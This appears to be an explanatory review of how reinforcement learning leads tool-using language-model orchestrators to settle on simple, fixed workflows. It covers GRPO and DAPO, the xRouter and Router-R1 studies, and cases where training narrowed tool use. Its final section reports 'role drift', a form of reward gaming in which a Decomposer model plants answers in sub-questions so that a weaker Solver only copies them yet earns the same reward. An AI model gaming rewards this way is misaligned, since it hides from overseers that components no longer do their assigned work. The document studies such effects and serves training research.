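# Why Reinforcement Learning Tends to Teach Tool-Using Language Models Simple Pipelines

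## How an orchestrating model works and how reinforcement learning trains it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current systems also let the model run a web search, execute code or pass a question to another model, and then read the result. An orchestrator is a language model that decides which tools and other models to call, in what order, and how to use their results. Developers often train orchestrators by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score depends only on the final result, an orchestrator often settles on a short and nearly fixed routine, even when the system allows far more complex ones.

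### One task handled twice

Suppose a user asks how household electricity prices in Spain and Poland changed over the past five years, and why they diverged. In a simple pipeline, the orchestrator sends the question to one strong model and returns the reply, perhaps lightly reformatted. It would handle a question about tax law or chess openings in much the same way, and its next step would not depend on the reply.

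A second orchestrator with the same tools starts two searches at once, one for each country. It sends the results to a cheap model with an instruction to extract the yearly prices. The Polish figures come back in mixed units, so it sends those pages to a stronger model. It then writes a draft, checks it, and finds that the Spanish prices include tax and the Polish ones do not. It runs one more search and rewrites the comparison.

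The two simultaneous searches are *parallel processing*, which means running several calls at the same time. The move to a stronger model is *dynamic switching*, which means changing the tool or model in response to an intermediate result. Rewriting the draft is *iterative refinement*, which means improving an answer over several rounds. In *xRouter*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to route questions and hoped all three behaviors would emerge, but none did.

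Engineers can design the richer kind of workflow themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a product in which a lead agent analyses the request, devises a strategy and launches several specialised search agents in parallel. Such products are weak evidence about what reinforcement learning finds unaided. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, points out that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding products with parallel agents, does not disclose whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train the coordination.

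### Tool calls, rollouts and policies

A tool call is short, structured text in which the model names a tool and its arguments, such as a search engine and a query. The software around the model recognises this text, runs the tool and adds the output to what the model reads next. The model then writes either another call or a final answer. Anthropic therefore defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

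An orchestrator can also call another model. A sub-agent is a model instance that the orchestrator starts to carry out one part of the task, with its own instructions and context. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which the orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task, rather than using a set fixed in advance, and can give them different roles and tools and run several at once. Zhang divides the orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. Among the 84 works in that survey, which runs to May 2026, Zhang found no explicit reinforcement-learning method for training the decision of when to stop.

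A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the question through all calls and results to the final answer. *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example. The model turns a user's question into a search query, a search tool returns passages, the model writes an answer from them, and a function scores that answer. This rollout contains two actions by the model and one score at the end. Many real tasks offer only this kind of score, called an outcome reward, because judging an intermediate step, such as the search query, takes too much work.

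A model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. It chooses one action at a time and need not contain an explicit plan such as "search twice, then compare". A workflow is exactly as probable as the sequence of choices that makes it up, so to make a workflow more common, training has to raise the probability of the individual choices in it.

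Before reinforcement learning, developers usually use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate example rollouts. SFT raises the probability of each action in the examples, regardless of the reward that action would have earned. It can teach the format of a tool call or a whole workflow, but only formats and workflows that appear in the examples.

### One round of training

The most common training method in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares several attempts at the same question.

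Take the electricity question again, and suppose a checker can compare the final figures with a reference answer. The current policy produces a group of eight rollouts. (Real groups are often larger: 64 per question in *DeepSeekMath*.) Because the policy is probabilistic, the eight differ; some may search, others may answer from memory. The checker gives 1 to each rollout with a correct final answer and 0 to the rest. Say that two succeed. GRPO then computes for each rollout *i* an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group:

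A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the rollout's reward. The mean of the eight rewards is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the same convention of dividing by the group size inside the root. Dividing by seven instead would give +1.62 and −0.54. The advantages sum to zero, and they would be the same if the checker gave +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, because they depend only on how the rewards in the group compare with each other.

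The last step updates the model to make the tokens of the two successful rollouts more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a pointless search in a successful rollout also becomes more likely. The update should apply only to tokens the model generated, so software for multi-turn training masks the text that tools returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists a missing mask among the standard mistakes, because training without one teaches the policy to mimic tool outputs.

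The advantage formula itself does not favour short workflows. Suppose six of the eight rollouts follow the simple pipeline, two follow a richer workflow, and half of each kind succeed. Every success then has an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, so the advantages sum to zero for each kind of workflow. A systematic drift towards the simple pipeline must have another cause, such as a difference in success rate, a penalty for cost or length, or an imbalance in which workflows the policy samples.

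Over many rounds, the arithmetic concentrates the model's probability on fewer choices. Researchers track this with policy entropy, which *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines as the uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the tokens of its responses. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural-log units), while one with odds of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06. As training reinforces choices that scored well before, entropy tends to fall and the rollouts in a group grow more alike, so comparing them provides less training signal.

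### What DAPO changes

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) is a variant of GRPO that addresses this loss of variety and some other defects. Several of the orchestration experiments use it. *DAPO* (2025) reports that in early runs with PPO and plain GRPO, entropy dropped quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Part of the cause was clipping, which limits how far a single update can move probabilities. With the usual setting, the training objective gives no further reward for raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so rare tokens can gain slightly more probability in each update.

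The second change is dynamic sampling. If all members of a group score alike, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. DAPO discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. For an orchestrator, this means that questions the simple pipeline always answers correctly drop out of training. Questions that no rollout answers correctly also drop out, including any that a rich workflow would have solved if the policy had ever produced it.

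DAPO's remaining two changes concern response length. GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses, so a token in a long response counts for less than one in a short response. DAPO instead weights all tokens equally. It also increases the penalty for overlong responses gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the maximum length, because a sudden penalty at the cut-off could punish sound reasoning just for being long.

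With all four changes, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, rose from 30 to 50 points, and dynamic sampling accounted for the last eight. The model gave single responses without tools, so the result does not show that DAPO helps a model discover workflows. There is broader support for DAPO's effect on entropy. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why GRPO tends to lose entropy and DAPO partly preserves it.

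### Two things called collapse

The literature uses "collapse" for two very different outcomes. One is a breakdown of training. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 multi-turn tool-use questions, and its performance fell abruptly to near zero. Fragments of tool-call markup first appeared in ordinary replies. Later the model produced little except the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the message. The underlying skill seems to have survived, since models trained directly with GRPO held up comparatively well when the test used a different format. Training went smoothly when this model first received supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another tool-use dataset, but a second model could still break down after SFT.

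Breakdowns of this sort are easy to see. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, lists falling reward, invalid responses and exploding gradients (the gradient is the size and direction of an update) among the symptoms. *RAGEN* (2025) found that recovery was unlikely after the gradient spiked, which happened at step 170 in one of its test environments and step 90 in another.

"Collapse" can also mean convergence to a simple policy that still scores well, and this is the kind that concerns orchestrators that settle on a fixed routine. It is easy to miss because the reward is rising. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from a model that already knew how to zoom into parts of an image and trained it with DAPO on questions about spatial relations. Accuracy rose to 59.2%, but the share of rollouts that used the zoom tool fell from around 20% to about 2%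 over the first 80 steps. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows the same pattern in a small language model. Under the baseline training method, accuracy on the training questions improved while the model increasingly answered without tools. The Kimi team's "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator works alone although it could run sub-agents in parallel, is another example.

Entropy doesn't reliably distinguish healthy learning from this second outcome. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) note that entropy may fall simply because the model has become competent and confident. It can also stay steady during what they call "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning varies in wording from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the input. To detect this, they split the total variety of the reasoning into the variety among attempts at the same input, which entropy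 measures, and the dependence of the reasoning on the input, which entropy misses. An estimate of this dependence correlated with final performance at +0.39, whereas the entropy measures correlated weakly and negatively, between −0.11 and −0.14. They measured reasoning text, but the same problem plausibly occurs in workflows, since an orchestrator can word its one call differently each time and still always make the same call. A better test is whether its choice of steps changes with the question and with what the tools return.

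A workflow that never changes may be the best policy for the given reward. If one call to a strong model answers nearly every training question, a second search adds expense and another chance of error, so it is better to skip it. But training can also settle on a fixed workflow when a better one exists. In the earlier group of six simple rollouts and two rich ones, for example, three of the simple ones might succeed while both rich ones fail because the model is still bad at merging search results. Each rich rollout then has an advantage of about −0.77, so the update makes the rich workflow rarer. The model gets less practice at it, and a strategy that might eventually have earned more reward disappears before the model learns to use it well. The simple pipeline is then a local optimum, meaning that every small change to it looks worse even though a very different strategy would be better.

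The two cases can look identical because in both, reward rises during training and the model ends up with a short routine. Telling them apart requires comparing the trained policy with a richer one on the same tasks, using the same reward. If the richer policy earns more, training got stuck. If it does not, any problem is with the reward or the choice of tasks.

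## The xRouter experiment and what its set-up allowed

In October 2025 a team at Salesforce AI Research published xRouter, a system in which a small language model either answers a question itself or calls a larger, paid model for help. Qian and colleagues built it mainly to save money on commercial models, and most of their results concern those savings. They also described what the router failed to learn. Those remarks are the most direct statement of the tendency towards simple pipelines, so it matters how far the experiment supports them.

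### The router and its training

The router is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When it calls another model, it can also set that model's instructions and the randomness of its output. In the main evaluation, it could choose from twelve OpenAI and Google models, from GPT-5 and o3-Pro down to cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano. During training, the team kept changing the list of models and their prices so that the router would learn to read the models' descriptions instead of memorising which model to call.

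The training questions came from Reasoning360, a collection of reasoning problems. Qian and colleagues graded each question by how often Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, solved it, then sampled from easy, medium and hard tiers. Their released scripts define hard questions as those with a pass rate below 15%. They also added small talk and simple factual questions, because a router trained without questions it can safely answer alone may learn to delegate everything.

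The team used DAPO to train three routers and limited each rollout to three turns. A router earned a reward only for a right answer, and the reward shrank as its calls became more expensive. The three routers differed in the strength of this cost penalty (λ), which was 1, 2 or 3.

### Accuracy and cost

The figures below, from Qian and colleagues, compare different models as routers. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by average cost per question in US cents. Codeforces contains programming problems, and the other three benchmarks contain mathematics problems.

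| Router | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench | AIME-24 | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 74% / 0.46 | 57% / 0.49 | 19% / 0.85 | 28% / 1.65 |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% / 0.13 | 82% / 0.18 | 77% / 0.41 | 49% / 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95% / 0.40 | 83% / 0.52 | 93% / 1.03 | 55% / 1.57 |
| GPT-5 | 97% / 2.12 | 84% / 2.87 | 89% / 5.75 | 51% / 1.56 |
| xRouter, λ = 1 | 93% / 0.33 | 81% / 0.46 | 81% / 0.91 | 50% / 1.29 |
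| xRouter, λ = 2 | 94% / 0.22 | 83% / 0.32 | 74% / 0.68 | 52% / 1.11 |
| xRouter, λ = 3 | 91% / 0.29 | 80% / 0.41 | 78% / 1.00 | 51% / 1.30 |

Training clearly achieved what the reward was designed to encourage. The same 7B model went from 19% to at least 74% on AIME-24, and on Olympiad Bench the λ = 2 router came within a point of GPT-5 at about a ninth of the cost. However, GPT-5-nano cost less than the λ = 2 router on all eight benchmarks in this part of the study and was never more than six points behind it. GPT-5-nano was slightly ahead on AIME-24 and on HumanEvalPlus, a set of coding tasks.

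Unexpectedly, the router trained with the stronger cost penalty (λ = 3) cost more per question than the λ = 2 router on six of the eight benchmarks. Qian and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty distorts training in unpredictable ways. They report only one router per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the result.

The researchers then compared xRouter with single models that answered every question themselves. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the λ = 2 router scored 71.7% and GPT-5 scored 85.9%, but the router cost only 13% as much. GPT-5-mini alone scored 76.8% and cost slightly less than the router. It also beat all three routers on AIME 2025, on two tests of chat and instruction-following, and on LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. Some of these margins are small. The one on AIME 2025 amounts to two questions out of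 30, but on LiveBench GPT-5-mini scored 78.6 and the best router scored 61.4.

The exception is LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where the λ = 2 router scored 67.7% and GPT-5-mini 28.3%. (The study's text attributes the top score to λ = 3, which scored 42.3%.) This lead is hard to trust because GPT-5 supposedly scored 17.6% on the same benchmark, far below the older GPT-4.1, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.1%. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 19.7% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. The evaluation software probably cut off or misread many of the reasoning models' answers.

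GPT-5-mini was in the router's pool, so a router that sent it every question and returned its replies unchanged would have been more accurate than xRouter on most of these benchmarks, often at the same or lower cost. Training did not produce this pipeline, even though it is about as simple as a pipeline can be.

### The routine it settled on

The router could answer directly without calling another model, write its own answer after reading other models' replies, or use a special function to return one of those replies unchanged. After training, it mainly alternated between the first two options. Like every other model the team tried as a router, it seldom returned a reply unchanged. Untrained routers, especially the GPT models, tended to answer directly even when instructed to delegate if uncertain.

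The trained router's choice of models was quite varied. On some benchmarks it called as many as seven models, and across tasks it called GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B most often. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B sent more than three quarters of their calls to GPT-5. When the team enlarged the pool, accuracy on four benchmarks generally held steady or rose, but costs also rose because the router picked stronger and more expensive models. The policy therefore responded to the question and to the models available, but the sequence of steps around its choice of model hardly varied.

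Qian and colleagues summarise this sequence as "analyze the query, pick a model, format the response". The dynamic switching, parallel processing and iterative refinement they had hoped for never appeared, despite what they call extensive training and careful reward design. In the model card for the released weights, they nonetheless say that the router coordinates multiple calls effectively on complex tasks, but they give no measurements of this. The negative account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and the team had reason to prefer the opposite result.

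They attribute this to reinforcement learning exploring too little. A simple routine already works reasonably well and an elaborate one is riskier, so the router learns to avoid failure, and training never reveals whether the elaborate routine could do better. They write that standard exploration techniques were insufficient, including epsilon-greedy exploration, which takes a random action now and then, and curiosity-driven methods, which typically give a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. To them, the limitation appears "fundamental rather than incidental".

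The xRouter paper advises developers to demonstrate complex patterns to the model before reinforcement learning begins. They would start with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic episodes, including some in which an elaborate workflow beats picking a single model, and then use reinforcement learning to adapt these behaviours to a particular goal. The advice follows from the paper's explanation, but the study did not test it.

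### Whether the router could have done otherwise

One sentence in the implementation details could undermine the whole finding. Qian and colleagues write that they "disable" fan-out (the number of models called simultaneously) and call depth (the number of calls in a chain) to keep delays and costs down. Taken literally, this rules out parallel calls and any further call once the router has read a reply. Such a router could not switch models or refine an answer, however well it explored. Its simple routine would result from the software settings and would not be evidence about reinforcement learning.

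The documentation for Qian and colleagues' released code gives a maximum of three turns for training. It describes a default "Agent Mode", in which the router can call multiple models and compare their responses, and a separate "Simple Mode", which restricts it to exactly one model per turn. The team therefore seems to have limited these behaviours without disabling them. This is uncertain because the documentation gives the defaults of the released code and does not state which mode produced the published routers.

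Under a cap of three turns, short versions of the missing behaviours were possible. The router could ask a cheap model, reject the reply, ask a stronger one and then answer. Longer workflows were not possible, such as the richer treatment of the electricity question, which needs at least four successive rounds of calls: the two searches, the extraction of prices, the repeat extraction by a stronger model and the follow-up search. If the cap reading is right, the experiment can help explain why the router did not learn to escalate once, but not why it did not learn a workflow that long.

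It is also unclear whether the router should have learned a more complex workflow. Qian and colleagues report no run in which they forced the router to use a complex workflow and that workflow scored higher under the same reward. Without that comparison, training may have failed to find a better workflow, or an extra call on a self-contained maths or coding problem may have seldom changed the answer while always costing money, in which case the router was right to skip it.

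The results for GPT-5-mini lend some support to the idea that training got stuck, since the router plainly had not found the best policy available to it. But choosing a better model would have closed much of that gap without adding complexity. The final step may also have hurt performance, because a 7B model rewrites a much stronger model's answer and may introduce errors. The shortfall therefore suggests that the router had general weaknesses, and it is poor evidence that the specific problem was a failure to discover complex workflows.

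The study also does not report how many calls the router made per question as training went on. "Converges" suggests that the router started with more varied workflows and lost them, but it may never have produced any. This matters when choosing a remedy, because methods that preserve variety during training can help a model that sometimes chains calls together but do little for one that never does. Qian and colleagues state that epsilon-greedy and curiosity-driven exploration fell short, but they present no ablation, meaning a comparison of otherwise identical runs with and without the technique. Readers cannot tell how they implemented these methods, how long they ran them, or whether they ran them at all.

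xRouter offers a credible observation about one configuration, a 7B router with a cost penalty and at most three turns, trained on problems that a single strong model can often solve. Showing that the limitation is fundamental to reinforcement learning would require the same result with longer rollouts, without the cost penalty, and on tasks where a richer workflow demonstrably earns more reward.

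### Router-R1, which allowed several rounds

Four months earlier, *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) had already relaxed some of these conditions. It trained two even smaller routers, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with PPO. The router alternates between reasoning and calling a model from a pool of six, and it can make up to four calls before it answers. The calls run one after another, so parallel work is impossible here too. The main runs have no cost penalty. Apart from a penalty for malformed output, the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

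The training set combined 7,000 questions from Natural Questions, most of which need a single fact, with 7,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Zhang and colleagues tested the routers on seven question-answering benchmarks. The Qwen router made clearly more calls on the four multi-hop benchmarks than on the three simpler ones, so the length of its workflow depended on the kind of question. Qian and colleagues do not report this for xRouter.

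On average, the Qwen router matched the reference answer 41.6% of the time, compared with 33.8% for always calling the largest model in the pool and letting the untrained 3B model write the final answer from its reply. The extra rounds may not explain this gain, because Router-R1 also led by nine points or more on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where it made fewer calls. Some of the gain probably came from learning to phrase answers the way the benchmarks expect. Under F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the average lead shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.5. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for the trained router limited to one call, which would have isolated the value of the additional rounds.

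One baseline shows why a model might abandon more complex workflows early in training. When the untrained Qwen model was prompted to break each question into sub-questions and send each to a model of its choice, it averaged 28.8%, compared with 32.9% when prompted to pick one model for the whole question. For Llama, splitting up the questions lowered the average from 34.6% to 18.4%. The simpler routine would therefore tend to earn more reward at the start of training. Yet the trained routers did learn to make several calls. Their prompt may have helped, since it told them that they were "encouraged to explore and utilize different LLMs multiple times".

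The worked examples give some idea of what the additional calls did. In all three examples without a cost penalty, the router first passed the question almost word for word to Llama-3.1-70B. In one example, that call was enough. In another, the router made a second call to ask for a film director's birth year, which the first reply had already contained. The third question asked which of two directors had died earlier. The second call returned a date that pointed to the wrong film, but the router misread the comparison and so gave the correct answer, which would have earned full reward in training. Extra calls are thus a poor measure of sophistication, since much of this behaviour is a simple pipeline with a retry added.

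Router-R1, however, did show an example of the dynamic switching that Qian and colleagues looked for but did not find. In runs with a cost penalty, the router tended to start with a smaller model. In one example, the question was which of two old films had the older director. The router first tried Llama-3.1-8B, which replied that it could find neither film, then sent the same question to the 70B model and got the right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this escalation as an emergent strategy, but they only give examples and do not report how often it occurred.

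Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the cost penalty by weighting correctness and low cost, with the two weights adding up to one. With a weight of 0.6 on low cost, accuracy on four benchmarks stayed close to that of the router without a penalty. But at 0.7, costs fell by a further 72% to 78%, and accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop benchmark, dropped from 42.2% to 23.6%. Calling the largest model once scored 27.4% there and cost less, so the router had lost any advantage from a more elaborate policy on that benchmark. The cost figures combine the price of the models with the length of their replies, so we can't tell from them whether the router made fewer calls or just cheaper ones.

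Router-R1 and xRouter differ in training algorithm, tasks, prompt, pool and reward, so no single difference explains the contrast. But Router-R1 refutes the broadest version of the claim, because it shows that a reward for the final answer can teach even a 3B model to vary its number of calls with the type of question.

### Which models could learn to route

In early trials, Qian and colleagues failed to train Qwen2.5-3B as a router but succeeded with Qwen2.5-7B, and they suggest that a model may need a certain minimum size. In Router-R1, Zhang and colleagues succeeded with the instruction-tuned version of the same 3B model, so any minimum size must depend on the task and the training set-up. One likely factor is how clearly calling another model improves results. On Router-R1's factual questions, the 3B model alone averaged 13.5%, so calling almost any competent model improved its score.

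Qwen3-4B, from a newer generation, was hard to train in a different way. It kept trying to solve problems through long internal reasoning even when the team trained it to call other models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to habits from pre-training and conclude that newer models are not necessarily better routers. That may be right, but Qwen3-4B is also much smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, which succeeded, so their comparison mixes size with generation. Working without calls may also have been partly sensible, because a model that reasons well can often solve maths problems without help, and under xRouter's reward a correct answer without any calls avoids the cost penalty. Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of similar size under the same reward, with and without the cost penalty, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

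## Other cases where training narrows tool use

Unlike the xRouter team, several teams measured their models' behaviour both before and after training. The models at first called tools or divided up work roughly as intended. Training made this rarer or turned it into a formality, usually while the score went up.

### A visual agent that stopped zooming in

Kim and colleagues ran the most thorough of these studies. They started with Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that zooms in on an image by specifying a rectangle, which the software then crops and enlarges. They trained it on 1,200 questions about three-dimensional scenes, such as which of two objects a man in a photograph is facing, and rewarded only the final answer. They tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions on which Mini-o3 had scored 54.5% before this training.

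Accuracy rose while zooming nearly disappeared. Two known biases against long rollouts do not fully explain the decline in zooming, because Kim and colleagues excluded rollouts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures, and DAPO weights all tokens equally. They hypothesize that zooming is harder to do well because the model has to pick a region, take in a second image and combine it with the first over several turns.

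To find out whether the model had lost anything useful, they repeated the training under different rules.

| Training run | Rollouts with zooming, start to end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
| Zooming banned | none | 58.1% |
| Bonus for zooming | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy term added | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy term added, zooming banned | none | 57.8% |

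The ban applied in both training and testing. Under it, the model scored 1.1 points lower than in the run where it stopped zooming on its own, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned something from its early zooming. That gap is weak evidence by itself, because with 5,250 questions each score has a standard error of up to 0.7 points, and the team reports no repeat runs.

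The bonus gave extra reward to any rollout that was correct and contained at least one zoom. By the end of training, every rollout zoomed, but accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than without the bonus. A more selective scheme rewarded zooming only on questions where the model rarely zoomed. It raised the zoom rate to nearly 100% within 20 steps and also did little for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to where the model looked. At step 40 they sampled 50 rollouts for every training question and measured how much the crops overlapped, dividing the area two rectangles share by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for crops that don't overlap to 1 for identical crops. The average was 0.554 without the bonus and 0.557 with it, although the bonus produced about three times as many crops per question. In the example of the man, the crops from the run without a bonus clustered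 on his upper body, while the question also depended on a pushchair elsewhere in the picture. The reasoning before each crop grew more repetitive in both runs.

The entropy term rewards the model for keeping its choices spread out. When the term's weight was fixed, small values did nothing, and large ones produced mixed languages and repetitive loops. The team therefore set the weight at each step to 0.03 × (0.9 − entropy) whenever entropy fell below 0.9, and to zero otherwise. The overlap between crops dropped to 0.494, and the crops matched the nouns in the question about as well as before. Accuracy reached 62.9%, the highest of any run, though zooming still fell to 3%.

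The control run with both the entropy term and the ban scored 57.8%, no better than the ban alone. The entropy term therefore helped only when the model could zoom during training, even though the final model hardly ever zoomed. In another run, accuracy still reached 62.5% after the team switched off the entropy term 60 steps into training. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools act as scaffolding. They think early zooming draws the model's attention to parts of the image it would otherwise ignore, and the model later picks up the same information from the full picture.

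The five-point gap between the two entropy runs is far larger than sampling error, so access to the tool during training probably did matter. Scaffolding is a plausible reason, but one alternative is that Mini-o3's earlier training had made zooming a habit, and a ban may hurt the model simply by disrupting it. The 60-step run varied when the entropy term applied and left the tool available throughout. A direct test would allow zooming for the first 60 steps and then ban it, but the team reports no such run. The 62.9% is also slightly inflated because it is the best score reached during training on the benchmark itself.

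The decline in zooming replicated well. On SAT, a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, zooming fell from about 40% of rollouts to nearly none, and a bonus again raised it to 100%. The next experiment used VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical images, and a different agent with tools for reading text, detecting objects and outlining regions. Tool use fell in the plain and entropy runs and rose to almost 100% with the bonus. The methods ranked in the same order as before, with plain training scoring 46.34%, the bonus 47.23% and the entropy term 48.78%. These percentages correspond to 209, 213 and 220 right answers out of 451, the size of the dataset's usual test set. The differences are small enough that the medical experiment is weak evidence about which method is better.

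Plain training got stuck in this case, since a better policy existed under the same answer reward. But that better policy also answered almost every question without a tool, and the run that always zoomed gained almost nothing. Plain training did worse because its attempts lost variety early on.

Other teams call this decline "interaction collapse". Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, report that vision models trained by reinforcement learning often learn to use fewer tools and fewer turns. They counter this with a reward for tool use and report strong performance, which seems to conflict with the failure of the bonus described above. However, they also changed how they sample, filter and rank rollouts, so the tool reward may not explain the result. *ASTER* (2026) describes the same decline in models that use tools for mathematics and traces it largely to the example rollouts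 used before reinforcement learning. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DR-MMSearchAgent*, study agents that search with both text and images, and attribute the decline to a reward that arrives only at the end and a context full of redundant material.

### A model that made one call at a time

Training can also change when a model calls tools without reducing the number of calls. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a model that covers English and eight Indian languages and has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. They ran GRPO twice from the same supervised checkpoint. One run used mathematics, structured outputs, multiple-choice questions and a simulated workplace in which the model calls tools over several turns. The other added instruction-following in Indian languages, with a reward for answering in the right script.

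After 40 steps, the model from this second run usually made only one tool call per message. Some categories of BFCL v4, a tool-calling benchmark, require several independent calls in a single message, such as when a user wants the weather in two cities. The model's scores in these categories fell close to zero, while its accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose from 34% to 58%.

The model could still produce the missing calls, and it did so in 95 of the 96 cases Raj and colleagues examined when they gave it another turn. They link the habit to the simulated workplace, where calls and observations alternate, so a model trained there learns to send one call and wait for the result. The reward did not discourage this, since it had no bonus for speed and put zero weight on response length. On the earlier electricity question, such a model would search for Spain, wait, and then search for Poland, finding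 the same pages but using an extra round trip. The Kimi team's serial collapse is a similar loss of parallelism among sub-agents.

The evidence for this cause is circumstantial. Both runs included the simulated workplace, so both models should have picked up the habit, but Raj and colleagues discuss parallel calls only for the second. That run also differed from the first in its tasks, rewards and group size, and the team trained with a single seed. The comparison with the supervised checkpoint combines evaluations run weeks apart, on software versions the team could not recover. These problems probably don't explain a fall to nearly zero, but they might have changed the exact size of the multi-turn gain.

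The habit seems to help with some tasks and hurt with others. This model scored 26.9 points higher than the model from the first run on the telecom part of TauBench, a test of interactive tool use, but 10.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. Raj and colleagues suggest that taking turns suits conversation but slows or hinders autonomous work in which the model could batch its actions. But the model also lost 13 points on LiveCodeBench, so weaker programming could account for much of the lower SWE-bench score.

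Training can erode skills that the reward does not cover. After the first run, the model's F1 score for extracting answers from passages rose from 67 to 79 in English but fell from 37 to 17 in Indian languages.

### Pipelines that keep their form

A system can keep making all its calls after they have stopped mattering. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) calls this "role drift", where one part of a system stops doing its assigned job while the system's accuracy holds steady or improves.

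In the main experiment, a 7B model called the Decomposer receives a question that requires several facts, along with passages that contain them. It must split the question into simpler ones, writing "#1" wherever a later sub-question needs the answer to the first. A much smaller 0.5B model, the Solver, answers the sub-questions in order and returns the final answer. Training rewarded only that answer. Over ten epochs (passes through the training questions), accuracy rose by 31 points to 55%. The share of sub-questions that contained an answer the Solver was supposed to find also rose from 14% to 60%, tripling in a single epoch after the fourth.

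One test question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The Decomposer should have written one sub-question asking where Imperial is and another asking which county borders "#1". Instead it used the passages to identify the county as Pecos County, Texas, and put that name in the next two sub-questions, which left the Solver one fewer fact to find. In the extreme case, the Solver only copies an answer it was given, and it earns the same reward as if it had solved the question. Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak Solver, partly because real systems often pair a capable planner with cheaper worker models and partly because a weak Solver increases the incentive to take this shortcut.

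To estimate how much of the gain came from planted answers, they trained the system again with a penalty called Role Anchor. It uses two prompts, one that describes the Decomposer's role and a neutral one. For each candidate next token *v* after the text so far, *h*, it computes

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt)

This measures how strongly the role prompt pushes the model towards that token. The penalty grows as the pattern of these pushes moves away from what it was before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't penalize changes that affect the model's predictions equally under both prompts. With the penalty, the share of sub-questions with planted answers stayed at 14%, and the accuracy gain shrank from 31 points to 5.7. Across three training runs, the penalty removed an average of 86% of the gain, with a spread of 19 points.

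That figure may overstate the shortcut's role, because a penalty can also block legitimate improvement. When Cao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, accuracy fell at the middle settings and partly recovered at the strongest one, which suggests that the penalty does more than remove planted answers. They do not report a cleaner test, which would be to take the model trained without the penalty, replace each planted answer with its placeholder, and measure how far accuracy drops.

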